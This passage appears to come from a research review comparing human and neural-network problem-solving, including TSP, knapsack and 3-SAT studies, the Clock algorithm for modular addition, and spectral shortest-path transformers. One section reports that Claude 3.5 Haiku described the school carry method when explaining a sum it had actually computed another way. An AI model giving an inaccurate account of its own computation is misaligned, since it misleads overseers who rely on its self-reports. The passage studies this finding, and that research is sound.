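Rewording a problem changes the text but not the size of the instance, so it cannot reveal a size limit of this kind. The graphs in the colouring test by Duchnowski and colleagues had four to nine points. A network with an exact procedure for colouring graphs of up to nine points could pass every version of that test and still fail on a graph with ten.

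## Why accounts of human problem-solving may not fit models

People use or teach methods such as carrying digits, undoing a wrong guess, filling in forced Sudoku cells and going to the nearest city first. Researchers have looked for these methods inside networks, and they are easy to recognise in a model's written text. Decades of psychology would help to explain models if they solved problems as people do, but psychologists know less about how people solve hard problems than one would expect from these familiar methods.

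### How people solve NP-hard problems

People draw good travelling-salesman tours by eye. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues had 40 people connect between 10 and 120 dots on a screen. On maps with more than 70 dots, their tours were about 11 per cent longer than the best ones a computer found. The average time grew almost in proportion to the number of dots, by about 1.7 seconds per dot. A map with 120 dots has about 3 × 10^196 tours, so the participants can't have searched more than a tiny share of them.

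Dry and colleagues argue that these times are also evidence against people using standard algorithms such as the nearest-neighbour rule, because the work a computer does to run them grows at least as fast as the square of the number of dots. Their argument assumes that people compare distances one after another. If people can see the closest dot at a glance, the rule takes one step per dot, and the time grows in proportion to the number of dots.

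MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, tested whether a map's difficulty depends on the number of points inside its boundary, the convex hull, rather than the total number. They proposed that people start from the hull and work the inner points into it. Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *The roles of the convex hull and the number of potential intersections*, reviewed evidence for and against this account and considered an alternative that works locally. The tours alone can't easily settle the dispute, because good tours mostly visit the hull points in order, whatever method people use.

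Researchers can record more of the search when people solve the knapsack problem. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight instances on a computer that tracked every item they added or removed. The participants found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts, but their answers averaged 97.4 per cent of the maximum value. Randomly filled knapsacks would have averaged 85.3 per cent.

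Participants first favoured the items with the most value per unit of weight, as in a greedy rule, and then searched for improvements. To test this account, Murawski and Bossaerts used a measure, k, which is the smallest number of items a solver has to put in first so that the greedy rule can complete the best knapsack. Suppose a knapsack holds a weight of 10, and the items have weights 6, 5 and 5 and values 9, 7 and 7. The greedy rule takes the item of weight 6 and has no room for another, which gives a value of 9. If the solver first puts in one of the items of weight 5, the rule adds the other and reaches a value of 14, so k is 1.

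Success fell as k rose, but it showed no significant link with the memory required by dynamic programming, an exact method. That method would have needed about 109 bits for one of the instances, many times the capacity of human working memory. Eight instances provide limited evidence for distinguishing between these measures, but the pattern fits a greedy start followed by a limited search.

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) tested people on small yes-or-no versions of three problems: 3-SAT formulas with 5 variables, maps with 20 cities and knapsack problems with 6 items. Average accuracy was 83 to 87 per cent, and on all three problems it was lower near the threshold at which half of random instances have a solution. On 3-SAT, however, people spent the most time on formulas with the highest ratios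 of clauses to variables, which have more clauses to read. R1 also wrote long texts for such formulas.

Franco and colleagues conclude that people rule out groups of candidates without trying each one. On travelling salesman instances without a solution, people took longer when the permitted length was only just too short for any tour. If they had only tried candidates at random, these instances should all have taken about equally long, because no candidate ever succeeds. The corresponding result for 3-SAT was inconclusive.

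### What thinking aloud can reveal

Psychologists also ask people to describe their thoughts as they solve a problem. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argue that such reports can be reliable if people say only what they are already attending to in short-term memory. If the researcher asks for anything else, such as the reasons for a choice, people have to infer an answer. Reports also miss steps that have become automatic with practice.

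General questions asked after the task are especially risky. Someone asked whether they used subgoals could say "yes" without remembering any, so that answer is weak evidence that they did. A description of specific subgoals is much stronger evidence if they fit the problem and the person's other behaviour.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested how much thinking aloud changes people's thinking by giving 24 students four kinds of task. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose between two gambles. It had no significant effect on anagrams or on a test of visual patterns. When students solved problems silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards, their reports showed substantial forgetting or invention on all four tasks.

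A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, but the model also uses the text as its memory, whereas a person can keep thinking without speaking. Asking a model how it found an answer is less like having a person think aloud than like asking them afterwards how they solved the problem.

### Equal answers from different procedures

People, DPLL and many language models all do worse, or work longer, near the 3-SAT threshold, but this doesn't show that they use the same method. The measures of difficulty that Franco and colleagues tested are useful because they don't assume a particular algorithm. If the same instances are hard for very different methods, we can't use those instances to identify which method a solver is using.

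There are also reasons to expect models to use different methods from people. People can hold only a few items in mind, but attention in a transformer can compare a position with every earlier one in a single step. The 2-SAT network of Palumbo and colleagues tests 32 assignments in parallel, while a person would have to test them one after another. But a person can keep thinking without writing anything down, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

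Models also learn differently from people. A child learns column addition from a teacher who shows the steps, but the small transformers of Quirke and colleagues learned only from finished sums, without any explanation of how to carry. This training rewards correct predictions, so the resulting method need not be one a teacher would choose. Two networks trained from scratch show how unfamiliar the method can be.

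### Adding numbers as angles

To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, a person would usually add the numbers and subtract 12, which gives 2. This is modular addition. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method in a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. The transformer turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities. Zhong and colleagues later called this method the Clock.

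On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270 degrees, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150. To add angles x and y, it uses

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

In the example, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is the position of 2 o'clock. The network never has to calculate 14 or check whether to subtract 12, because 420 degrees and 60 degrees have the same cosine and sine.

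To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate with angle z a score of cos(x + y − z). The right answer, 2 o'clock, scores 1, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock both score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the neighbours' scores would be even closer to 1. The network therefore repeats the calculation with several angles per step and adds up the scores. On the clock, adding a second calculation with 150 degrees per hour gives the right answer a total of 2 and every other candidate at most 1.

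The procedure has a fixed size because the network learns angles only for the numbers in its vocabulary. Many schools teach the trigonometric identities it uses, but not as a way to add whole numbers.

### Finding a route by distances between edges

The second network finds the shortest route between two points of a graph, which isn't an NP-hard problem. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on about a million examples, with graphs of 3 to 10 points. The networks appeared to give every edge (a connection between two points) a position in space and to use the distances between these positions. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues found no evidence of traditional methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores outwards from the start.

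The calculation starts with the line graph, which has one point for each edge of the original graph and connects two of these points if their edges meet. If A records which points of the line graph are connected, D is the diagonal matrix of how many connections each has, and I is the identity matrix, then its normalised Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) · A · D^(−1/2)

The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues serve as coordinates. These coordinates tend to place edges close together if few steps separate them in the graph.

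For a ring of seven points, A to G, the first two eigenvectors place the seven edges evenly around a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the distances between the edges at A and those at D are as follows.

| | CD | DE |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| GA | 1.95 | 1.95 |

At each point on the way from A to D, the method takes the edge that is closest to any edge at D. At A, the closest pair is AB and CD, so it goes to B. At B, BC is 0.87 from CD, so it goes to C. CD is one of D's edges, so the method takes it and reaches D. This is the shorter way around the ring, and the method finds it without exploring the other side.

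Cohen and colleagues implemented the method as an ordinary program, which found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of test cases, compared with 99.42 per cent for the transformer. As with the 2-SAT network, similar scores from two nearly perfect solvers are weak evidence that they work the same way. The program's score may also overstate the method's accuracy. One eigenvector was enough for about 80 per cent of graphs, but the researchers used more for others, apparently as many as each graph needed for a correct path.

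The internal evidence is better. In a model with four attention heads per layer, distances between the edge representations correlated at 0.92 with the spectral distances. Some second-layer heads attended to the edges at the current point and at the target, as the method requires. Cohen and colleagues also predicted that a network would fail if its vectors had fewer entries than the graph had edges. A model with 32-entry vectors did fail on graphs with up to 45 edges, but learned the task when they limited the graphs to 25 edges. These results are still mostly correlational. If patching one edge's representation to move it closer to those of the target's edges changed the route, that would be more direct evidence.

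### What Claude wrote about its addition

Language models can also write an explanation of how they solved a problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. One path estimates the sum, while another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

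When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. A plausible reason this description doesn't match the model's computation is that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to learn by itself how to add numbers within a forward pass.

A person who answers from habit might also give the textbook explanation afterwards, but Claude's case is clearer because researchers could compare its explanation with its computation. The comparison shows that a model's explanation can be fluent and mathematically correct but wrong about the method the model used. It doesn't show that every explanation is wrong. If the model had written out the column addition before answering, the written carry could have been part of the computation.

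Zhang, Chen and Chen asked models solving 3-SAT problems to report their total numbers of guesses and backtracks. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, such totals are less reliable than a record of each guess as it happens.

### The case for shared mechanisms

By contrast, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday situations. In the terms used for NP-hard problems, this pattern matching would be a mixture of learned heuristics and memorised patterns.

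One study gave short scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. In one scenario, a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around. The painting is still north of him, but many people say it is now to the south. The table compares people's accuracy with the results of Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched them best. The last column is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so a negative value means the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

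| Type of scenario | People correct | Gemma's average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Compass directions, nearby objects | 58% | −7.3 |
| Compass directions, distant places | 64% | −2.5 |
| In front, behind, left or right, nearby objects | 67% | 1.3 |
| In front, behind, left or right, distant places | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |

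Across all categories and question formats, the correlation was 0.89. The similarity also held for individual questions, and simple measures of word frequency and predictability didn't fully explain it. A second group of people often repeated their wrong answers when they saw the same question again, so people's mistakes were not just lapses of attention.

To look for a cause, Studdiford and Lupyan made two altered versions of each scenario. One changed a relation, such as "north" to "south", and therefore the right answer. The other changed only the content, such as the painting to a mountain. They patched activations from each altered version into the original, one attention head at a time, to find which heads were more sensitive to the relation and which to the content. Zeroing the content-sensitive heads reduced Gemma's match with people much more than zeroing the same number of relation-sensitive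 or random heads.

This is good evidence that irrelevant content affects the model's answers, but weaker evidence that people use the same mechanism. The experiment didn't examine the mechanism in people, and training a network to predict human text can lead it to reproduce human errors whatever mechanism it uses. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, so part of the lost similarity may reflect general damage to the model. These heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect all later layers.

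The responses to these scenarios could have another explanation. If coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people correctly say that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaces coffee in the scenario, fewer than 1 per cent say that it gets colder. People may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, since otherwise there would be little reason to mention the stove. Models could learn the same assumption from stories without sharing the rest of human reasoning.

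The strongest models were also less similar to people. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 answered 90 and 87 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 71 per cent for people, and avoided many of the mistakes people made. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models have learned abstractions better suited to the task, rather than more abstract representations, but acknowledge that they couldn't inspect the models' internals.

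A more general reason to expect accounts of human problem-solving to fit models is that models are trained on human text. Phi-4-Reasoning starts with a nearest-neighbour tour and edits it, much as Murawski and Bossaerts' participants started with a greedy knapsack and then searched for improvements. The model may have learned this approach from people's descriptions of it. Those descriptions cover the steps that people put into words, so the similarity is more likely to hold for a chain of thought than for the computation inside each forward pass.

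Some internal features also resemble human concepts, such as the Sudoku transformer's features for rows, columns and boxes, and the travelling-salesman solver's boundary features. But the rules of Sudoku are stated in terms of rows, columns and boxes, so any good solver has to take them into account. Such features may reflect the structure of the problem more than similarities between networks and people.

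### Testing a human-style explanation

To justify a human-style explanation, researchers need inputs or interventions for which the human method and the alternatives would give different results. Suppose a network is adding 36 and 59, and researchers could change only the last digit it has computed, from 5 to 8, the last digit of 39 + 59. Under the school method, the carry and the tens digit stay the same, so the answer should be 98. If the network instead combines the last digit with a rough range of 88 to 97, the answer should be 88, the only number in that range ending in 8.

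The prediction should hold for many new sums, not just one, and it should fail on a network with random weights. Quirke and colleagues' small transformers passed a similar test, so we can say that they carry digits when they add, even though nobody taught them the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying in words, but we can't say that it used the method.

For the knapsack problem, researchers could start with the measure k. If a model works as Murawski and Bossaerts think people do, its accuracy should fall as k rises, even among instances with the same number of items and equally long descriptions. Researchers would then have to find where the model represents each item's value per unit of weight and exchange these representations between two items. If the model uses them as the greedy account predicts, it should consider the other item first after the exchange. Many algorithms start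 greedily, so the model should also go on to try the same kinds of item swaps as people do.
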